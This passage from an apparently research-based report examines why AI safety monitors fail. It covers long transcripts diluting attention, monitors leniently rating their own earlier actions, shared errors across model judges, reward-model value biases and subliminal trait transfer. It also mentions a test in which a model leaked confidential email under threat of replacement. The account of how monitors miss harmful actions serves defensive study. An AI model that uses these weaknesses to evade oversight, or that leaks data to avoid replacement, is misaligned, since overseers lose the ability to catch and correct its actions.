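Using a model does not change its weights, so a monitor that starts each case with a fresh context is in the same state for its ten-thousandth case as for its first. No experiment is needed to show that such a monitor doesn't tire in this sense, but a developer can lose the advantage by giving a monitor many cases in one conversation.

Martin and Roger pointed out in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026) that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, the word-pieces in which models read text, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. The term "context rot" comes from a forum comment that Willison (2025) recorded on his blog, about output getting worse as a conversation gets longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) then tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on tasks as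 simple as copying a list of repeated words. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it makes retrieval software, which keeps inputs short, but later work has mostly agreed with it.

### Why long inputs cause trouble

A model draws on its context through a mechanism called attention. For each new token it produces, it scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the relevant passage has a score of s and each other token j has a score of sⱼ, the passage's share is:

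a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Suppose the passage has a weight (e^s) of 1,000 and every other token has a weight of 1. The passage gets half of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, 1% among 99,000, and about 0.1% among 800,000. Researchers call this dilution. A real model has many attention mechanisms working in parallel, and some may give the passage much more weight.

The effect of dilution depends on what the extra text contains. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked five small models to recall a code number from a long text. Padding the text with random words or numbers barely reduced one model's accuracy, even at 32,000 tokens. When the padding consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different number for the same item, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at the longer lengths. The attention left on the correct statement predicted failures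 far better than length did. Performance held up until that attention had dropped by about half, then fell steeply, so a model could look reliable at one length and fail at a somewhat greater one.

Instructions can lose influence too, because they usually come at the start of the context. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text, and measured how much the models' internal states still differed. After t tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to t^(−α), with α between 0.55 and 0.7 for trained models, so ten times as much text leaves 20% to 28% of the difference. These measurements covered about 2,000 tokens, and a faint trace of an instruction may still be enough for a large model to follow it. When Xiang increased attention to the instruction, the model followed it better but also began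 repeating it in its answers.

Attention dilution does not fully explain poor performance on long inputs. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a design that performed poorly on longer inputs even though its attention stayed equally concentrated.

### Safety classifiers on long texts

The most detailed evidence on monitoring concerns guardrails, which are mostly small models trained to label a text safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them on short passages surrounded by neutral encyclopedia text. As the total length grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. In the six models it examined internally, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

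Chen and colleagues tested whether detection fell because the text was longer or because the harmful passage made up a smaller share of it. When they filled the whole text with copies of the passage, detection fell by only 18 points, so most of the original decline came from the passage's smaller share.

At 32,000 words, four of the guardrails sometimes gave answers that couldn't be read as verdicts, which distorts their false alarm rates. Among the other eleven, the average hit rate fell from 71% to 21% and the average false alarm rate from 13% to 5%. These guardrails became worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones (d′ fell from about 1.7 to 0.8) and more lenient (the threshold for flagging a text rose by about half a standard deviation). Psychologists have argued over the same two changes in human observers.

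Neutral padding caused problems for these guardrails but not for Liu's models, probably because the tasks differ. Liu's question specified the item to look up, whereas a guardrail has to recognise harm without being told what form it will take. Chroma likewise found that accuracy fell faster with length when the question was less similar to the sentence that answered it.

Checking the text in short pieces, and flagging it if any piece looks harmful, recovered most of the performance lost on long texts. Chen and colleagues found that a score combining misses and false alarms fell from 83 to 40 between the shortest and longest texts without splitting, and from 85 to 79 with it. But harmful texts were about as common as harmless ones in this test. A text of 32,000 words contains 63 pieces of up to 512 words, and if each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 47% of harmless texts would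 trigger at least one. A monitor that checks pieces separately also misses harm that shows only when several steps are read together.

### Frontier models on agent transcripts

Guardrails are much weaker than the general-purpose models that AI companies use as monitors. Martin and Roger tested three of the strongest models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. Each model was asked whether a transcript contained a harmful action. Some transcripts contained an obvious harmful action and others a subtler one. The researchers lengthened the transcripts by adding real, harmless coding work.

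After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed the subtler actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. Even the obvious actions became much harder to catch, and no model caught all of them in the long transcripts. Some instructions came after the transcript, immediately before the model's answer, so distance from the instructions cannot fully explain the misses.

The practical effect of "2 to 30 times" depends on the starting miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of harmful actions in short transcripts and has a 1% false alarm rate, and only the miss rate changes with length.

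| Transcripts | Miss rate | Missed, out of 1,000 harmful cases | d′ | False alarm rate needed to bring misses back to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 20 | 4.4 | 1% |
| Long, 2-fold rise | 4% | 40 | 4.1 | 2% |
| Long, 30-fold rise | 60% | 600 | 2.1 | 49% |

A company could tolerate the 2-fold rise in the miss rate by lowering the monitor's threshold and accepting twice as many false alarms. Offsetting a 30-fold rise the same way would mean flagging half of all harmless sessions. A miss rate can rise 30-fold only if it starts at 3.3% or less, so the monitor with the largest rise must have looked excellent when tested on short cases.

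The d′ values in the table are calculated assuming that false alarms stay at 1%. Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions to keep false alarms below 2% on harmless transcripts but did not measure the rate precisely. If the monitors also raised fewer false alarms as transcripts grew, part of the decline would reflect leniency rather than a reduced ability to tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

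Letting the models reason for longer usually reduced misses. Opus 4.6 held up much better with extended reasoning than without it, though it did not always use the extra reasoning it was allowed. A larger reasoning allowance did not help GPT-5.4 on the lengthened transcripts with subtler actions.

The researchers also inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions after each of the agent's tool calls (its commands to other software). They had noticed that models could recognise an obvious harmful action when the transcript stopped right after it, but missed it in the full transcript. The reminders increased detection of obvious actions but did not help with subtler ones. Running the monitor repeatedly as the session grew also helped, but required many more calls to the model.

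Training has been less successful so far. Martin and Roger trained the older GPT-4.1 on artificial examples of up to 65,000 tokens. The model improved greatly on a test that closely resembled its training but did not improve significantly on the subtler actions. Training it on made-up company records, such as spending approvals, made its performance on the subtler actions worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this study, and a developer would have to repeat the test on them to know whether the decline has shrunk.

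The decline is not universal even among older models. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had seven monitors compare two runs of an agent and decide whether one customer's data had leaked to another. As the records grew from 2 to 64 turns, two monitors lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven showed a gentle decline that matched none of the individual monitors. The short-record results did not predict which two would fail. The task was artificial and came with an exact rule for comparing the runs, which may have helped the other five stay accurate.

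### When length makes a monitor suspicious

More text can also lead a monitor to suspect harmless behaviour. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, used a task in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated each record from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The records came in matched pairs that differed only in whether the agent had broken a rule. The researchers call the difference between the average ratings the suspicion gap:

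suspicion gap = average rating of harmful records − average rating of harmless records

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between suspicion scores for harmful and harmless versions shrank to almost nothing in records of more than 50,000 tokens. In some records of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors rated the harmless versions as more suspicious than the harmful ones. No threshold can separate the two when their scores overlap like this.

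These results seem to contradict Martin and Roger's, in which long transcripts led monitors to miss harmful actions, but both are consistent with monitors becoming less able to tell harmful records from harmless ones. As that happens, a monitor that leans towards trust will miss more harmful records, and one that leans towards suspicion will raise more false alarms.

Length may not be the only reason for the collapse. For three of the four kinds of violation, about half of the text in records of over 30,000 tokens was artificial filler, far more than in shorter ones, so the long records also looked less like normal work. But the fourth kind had little filler, and its gap collapsed too. The monitors were also instructed not to treat an action as suspicious merely because nobody had explicitly authorised it, which may explain why they were poor at recognising some violations at every length.

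Yang and colleagues' remedy divides the work between two models. The first reads the whole record and writes a ledger, a neutral list of the relevant facts. The second reads only the ledger and rates it. With this arrangement, the suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation in the longest records. The arrangement also prevented a different failure, in which a monitor refused to judge a case, apparently because it treated the question as a request to help with a crime.

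The ledger had an advantage that a real monitor might lack, because the researchers wrote separate instructions for each kind of violation that specified what sort of fact the first stage should extract. Neutral wording sometimes removed signs of a violation, which led the second stage to give low ratings, and the weakest model gained little on the harder kinds of violation. Other work supports the general approach. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that monitors often do better with less information and proposed extracting relevant excerpts before judging them. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), *Parsing the Stream*, a model answered 85% to 87% of questions about an agent's work correctly from a condensed record, against 48% from the raw one, although the researchers had designed the questions together with the condensed format.

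### The "cognitive fatigue" index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the language of tiredness directly. Their Fatigue Index combines three measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, that a program can take every time a model writes a token:

FI = 0.40 × (loss of attention to the prompt) + 0.25 × (drift of the internal state) + 0.35 × (abnormal certainty or uncertainty about the next token)

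Across more than 27,000 answers, a higher index correlated with more repetitive text, at 0.82 to 0.86. With only the first 20 tokens, the correlations were about 0.4, so the index detects a breakdown better than it predicts one.

This is weak evidence about monitors. The nine models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and most of the experiments used one with 2.7 billion. The answers were at most 120 tokens long, and the index rose sharply within the first five, which hardly resembles gradual tiring. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the formula, but by itself it was worse than chance at identifying repetitive answers. Marwah and colleagues validated the index only for repetition and describe "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy.

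The index also concerns long writing, whereas a monitor usually reads a lot and writes little. Larger tests confirm that models struggle with long writing. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, found that the scores of seven open models fell by 62.8% when a task requiring continuous reading and writing grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. That is a concern for a monitor that must write a long ledger, but not for one that answers yes or no.

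### How the decline compares with the human one

| | People on a long watch | AI monitors on a long transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stricter threshold, lower sensitivity and lapses, in disputed proportions | Attention shared among more text, and probably weaker influence of instructions |
| Onset | Often within the first half hour | After an amount of text that varies widely between models |
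| Reversal | A break or an interruption | A fresh context, which restores the monitor completely |
| What helps | Rest, rotation and feedback | Shorter inputs, extracted facts, repeated checks, more reasoning and sometimes reminders |

Human observers get worse the longer they watch, but an AI monitor's decline depends on how much text is in its context, so an hour's wait between two steps of a session does not affect it. Urging did not help Mackworth's observers, but reminders did help monitors with obvious actions, perhaps because each reminder put the instruction next to the text it applied to.

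Starting afresh partway through a case can also remove evidence in the agent's favour. If the user gave permission early in a session, a monitor that reads only the last part may flag an action that was allowed. The commenter who coined "context rot" gave each new session a summary of the last one, which works only if the summary includes the right facts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents that had to carry out many dependent steps declined faster when their context was limited. This may also apply to monitors, which don't carry out the steps but may need to follow them.

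It is hard to say whether models or people decline more. Doubling a 2% miss rate adds 2 percentage points, much less than the 10 to 20 points that human observers lost in early laboratory studies, while a 30-fold rise adds 58. But 800,000 tokens is roughly 600,000 words, which would take a person about 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. No inspector would do that in one sitting. Martin and Roger tested only models, so a human reader might have missed even more.

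AI monitors therefore don't get worse over long hours or across many separate cases, but many of the models that researchers have tested do get worse when a single case is long. A monitor's miss rate on short transcripts doesn't reliably predict how it will perform on a session of several hundred thousand tokens.

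## Whether monitors favour themselves and models like them

A monitor can be biased even when nobody tries to sway it. Developers often ask a model to check its own work because a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to add. If the model is more lenient because the work is its own, harmful actions get through even without flattery, pressure or a misleading explanation. A model may also be more lenient when it judges the work of a similar model.

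### The same action in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions for correctness or risk. They kept each action the same and changed only where it appeared. In the baseline, the action was part of the user's message in a fresh context. In a second format, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the action and the rating in a single turn. There were four datasets:

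- **Code correctness.** Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how correct the fixes were. Software tests showed which ones worked.
- **Code risk.** The researchers planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code. The models then rated its risk or decided whether to approve it.
- **Computer use.** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prewritten situations, many of them involving phishing or scam emails.
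- **Leaks by email.** A model that handled a company's email, under threat of replacement, could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working code fixes from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The table shows the results for GPT-5 rating its own code. The last two columns are estimates that assume the ratings follow bell curves of equal width.

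| Where the code appeared | AUROC | d′ | Faulty fixes caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 3.3 | 95% |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 | 2.0 | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.7 | 54% |

The bias raised ratings more for faulty code than for working code, so resetting the threshold would not undo it. In one code-risk test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was its own. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting one of the models reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

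The action was the same each time, so differences in quality cannot explain these results. The model could also detect the problem, since it gave the action a bad rating in a fresh context.

### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Telling a model that it had written the insecure code had little effect on its ratings. When the code appeared in a fresh context, a model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale, whether it was told that it or another model had written the code. The large shifts came when the model had actually written the code and the conversation showed it doing so.

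Both conditions seem to matter. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's code in the monitor's earlier turn, the bias was usually much weaker and often absent. They conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way, though they did not identify how. The tendency to stay consistent with earlier agreement, which was strong in the Wharton experiments, may contribute, but it cannot be the full explanation if another model's code in the same position has so little effect.

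This makes the bias easy to overlook, because developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code, even when that code was presented as its own. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the format was harmless and deploy a self-monitor that performed much worse on its own code. The developer would also choose a threshold based on ratings unlike those in real use. A realistic test has to let the model produce the actions it will judge.

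Fixed examples do sometimes reveal a bias. The computer-use situations were all prewritten, and ratings still shifted. On prewritten essays about ethical dilemmas, the direction of the shift varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient towards essays presented as its own, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points stricter.

Moving the action to a fresh context largely avoids the problem but gives up the saving in computing power. Zhang and colleagues describe Claude assessing its own conversations in the kind of format where this bias appears. Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller in long working sessions. They also point out that a self-monitor with this bias can appear to collude with itself, although nothing in the experiments suggests a plan to deceive.

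Anthropic also tests its models for self-preference, and its evidence on labels is mixed. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer bias. The small effects in the first two models are reassuring about labels, but this kind of test would miss a bias that appears only when a model reviews its own earlier turns.

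*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find that labels affect scores. Ten recent models scored sets of story ingredients on a 7-point scale. Scores were 0.43 points higher when a set was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model", regardless of who had actually chosen it. Most judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's.

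The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of Chae's scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of Khullar's. Story ingredients are also a matter of taste, so a label can influence their scores more easily. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of 10 and lowered feasibility scores.

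### Do judges prefer their own answers because they are better?

Researchers call it self-preference when a judge favours its own answers over other models'. Tests of self-preference compare different answers, unlike the tests that moved one action around, so a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

One way to control for quality is to compare how different judges treat the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge on a panel ranked its own medical answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. The strength of this preference was not related to the quality of the judges' answers, but it did depend on the measure. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, which can happen when a judge marks all answers strictly.

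Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a more demanding control. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival, and measured how often it still chose its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's equally bad answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

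Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers to general-knowledge questions 65.4% of the time, but it also picked other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time. Only the 23.3-point difference was related to authorship. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would report exceeded the control rate for other models' wrong answers. Some judges showed no self-preference beyond that rate, but others did, especially several larger models.

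Most of the apparent favouritism therefore came from difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones. Using a different model as the monitor would avoid the original model's preference for itself, but the new monitor would be no better at spotting bad work unless it was also more capable.

Chae and colleagues likewise found little self-preference when they removed the labels. Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. But the average difference fell to almost zero once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The selections consisted of ready-made sentences, so no judge could recognise its own writing style, and the result may not apply to ordinary text.

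Some tests on ordinary output have also found no favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate code from their own company more favourably. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) checked three judges for leniency towards models from their own families and found none, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter on its own outputs. Newer models may be less partial, but these studies also used different tasks.

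### Models that resemble the judge

Using a different model as the monitor removes self-preference, but the new monitor may still think much like the model it watches. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how alike two models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

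If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. For multiple-choice questions, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

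Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

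Accuracy explains part of the pattern, since more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant for every judge.

Some of the higher marks may come from shared mistakes rather than favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so if it shares a mistaken belief with another model, it will mark that model's wrong answer as right. Hiding which model wrote the answer would not prevent this. The study cannot show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

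*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer models from their own family, as distinct from models with similar knowledge. Judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers written by other models. The difference between how often a judge chose its own family and how often it chose other families mostly reflected which family wrote the best answers. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased.

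The researchers therefore compared how much each family's own judge supported it with how much the other three judges did. All four judges favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Adding human ratings as a separate control for quality did not reduce the effect. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and they were also unreliable, changing their choice in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

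Familiarity may explain much of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that familiarity caused the effect. Familiarity would fit Chae's results, because a judge has no familiar wording to respond to when every selection uses the same prewritten sentences.

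### Mistakes that several models share

Even an impartial second monitor adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjustment for chance agreement. Harder questions accounted for only a small part of the trend.

Later studies confirm that models from different companies share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected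 if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these items were ambiguous, so the majority view may not always have been right. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on another task with clearer answers. Human panels also share errors, though Kohli estimates that they contained roughly twice as many independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

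*OSReward* (2026), an example closer to monitoring, tested judges of agents that operate computers. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. A second judge from another company would probably have the same weakness, so adding one would not reliably catch an agent that overstated its success.

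### What a second monitor adds

The effect of shared mistakes on a pair of monitors is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models make the same error. For monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses, it is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

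If each monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, the first term is 0.01 and the two square roots multiply to 0.09. The pair lets through 1% of harmful cases if their misses are independent, but 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The earlier example of two models that are each right 90% of the time and agree on 91% of questions also has a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful cases both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
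|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 (average for model pairs from different families) | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.39 (average for the panel of nine judges) | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% | 0% |

The correlations in the middle rows come from tasks other than monitoring, so they only indicate a plausible range. Within that range, a second monitor still catches about half or two-thirds of what the first one misses, which may well make it worth adding. But each additional monitor multiplies the difficulty of deceiving the network only if the monitors' misses are independent. In a standard statistical model in which some cases are harder than others for every monitor, ten monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would together miss about 1.3% of harmful cases, which is more than two independent monitors would miss. Ten independent monitors would miss one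 harmful case in ten billion.

One small benefit of correlation is that the monitors also share some false alarms, so together they flag fewer harmless cases. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases would together flag about 2% if their errors were independent, but about 1.5% if their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5.

Choosing monitors from different companies does not reliably stop them from making the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8%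 to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

The gain was so small because lower correlation reduces only the second term of the formula, while the first depends entirely on how often each monitor is wrong. A developer who swaps a good monitor for a worse one from another company may therefore gain nothing. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 monitors on sabotaged code and found that the better monitors agreed more, mostly because they caught the same real cases, and that mixing model families brought no measurable gain in detection. High agreement between two good monitors is therefore a problem only if they also miss the same cases.

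Finding that out normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute, in which two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, whichever claim is true. On three of the datasets, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes. It cannot reveal a mistake that both models make consistently, such as a false belief learned from the same training text.

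## How bias passes from a base model or teacher model into a monitor

Models from different companies can share a false belief because they learned from similar text. A monitor can pick up a bias in its values the same way, even if no person labels any cases for the monitor. The bias may already be in the base model, or it may come from a teacher model whose outputs the developer uses as training data.

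### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A reward model, like a monitor, starts as an ordinary language model. The developer makes it output a score instead of text, then trains it on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. If this training fully determined the scores, two reward models trained on the same pairs would rank answers alike, even if they were built on different language models.

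*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models keep value biases from the base models they are built on. It uses exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier use of the method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

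The newer study compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used two word lists that psychologists had validated, one for agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and one for communion, meaning relationships ("family", "love"). The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did and communion words lower, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

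Both the Gemma and Llama models favoured communion over agency, but the Llama models did so less strongly. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Llama models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive questions, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If such differences reflect values, they should reverse for answers to "the worst thing ever". The differences for agency, communion and care did reverse. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both positive and negative questions, so those differences may partly reflect which words a model tends to use.

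### How a difference in probability acts as a reward

Christian and colleagues traced the split to the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the same words as answers. Llama favoured words related to agency and Gemma favoured words related to communion, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

Such a difference in probability can itself act as a reward. Suppose a developer trains model B to earn a high reward r without straying too far from its original behaviour. Leaving out a scaling factor, the ideal result is a model A that gives each answer y to a question x this probability:

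p_A(y|x) = p_B(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x,y) = log p_A(y|x) − log p_B(y|x) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula works for almost any two models A and B, even if nobody trained one from the other. It gives the implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn B into A if B were trained on it.

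The table shows an example with invented probabilities. The last column multiplies the difference by the average of the two probabilities.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | log p_A − log p_B | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 40% | 5% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 10% | 50% | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| A nonsense word | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 4.61 | 0.00 |

The implicit reward for "Freedom" is 3.69 higher than for "Love". Training B on this reward would multiply its odds of answering "Freedom" rather than "Love" by about 40 (e^3.69), raising them from 1:10 to 4:1, the same as A's odds. The nonsense word has the highest reward, although neither model would say it. Weighting removes such words from the top of the ranking.

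In the real comparison of the two small instruction-following models, with Llama as A and Gemma as B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues then paired Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size, so a developer could not avoid the slant by choosing a larger model from the same family.

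### How much data it takes to weaken the slant

To see whether preference training removes the gap, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. The team then repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset and found that the amount of data mattered more than its source. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

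That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original models' abilities and may have preserved their biases too.

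A monitor that is just a general-purpose model with written instructions gets no comparable training, so any slant in that model carries over unless the instructions counteract it. If the slant made the monitor more lenient towards everything, the developer could reset the threshold to compensate. A slant tied to particular values would be harder to notice because it would affect only cases involving those values. Monitors with the same average performance could still differ in this way.

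Still, ranking "Freedom" above "Love" is very different from deciding whether an agent may delete a file. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but their experiments don't show how often a Llama-based monitor and a Gemma-based one would disagree about an agent's actions.

### Learning from a teacher's verdicts

A developer who cannot afford to run a large model on every case may train a smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to do this for judges. The large model (the teacher) scores a varied set of answers and gives reasons, the small model (the student) learns to reproduce those scores and reasons, and the developer checks the student against human ratings. The guide warns that a student trained by a single teacher inherits that teacher's biases, such as a preference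 for longer answers or for answers in a certain position.

A student model can inherit its teacher's biases by copying verdicts that contain them, but it does not always end up equally biased. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judges that first learned from a teacher's written reasoning were less biased than judges that learned only from labels, and the choice of teacher noticeably changed the result. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student could amplify the bias left in a partly corrected teacher, although some students became less biased than their teachers. Developers therefore have to test the student itself, because a test of the teacher can overestimate or underestimate the student's bias.

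### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which has four steps:

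1. Instructions tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student that starts from the same model trains on 10,000 of these sequences, without seeing the instructions.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instructions.

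The student models often came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal. The original study found similar effects when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait passed on was a tendency towards harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

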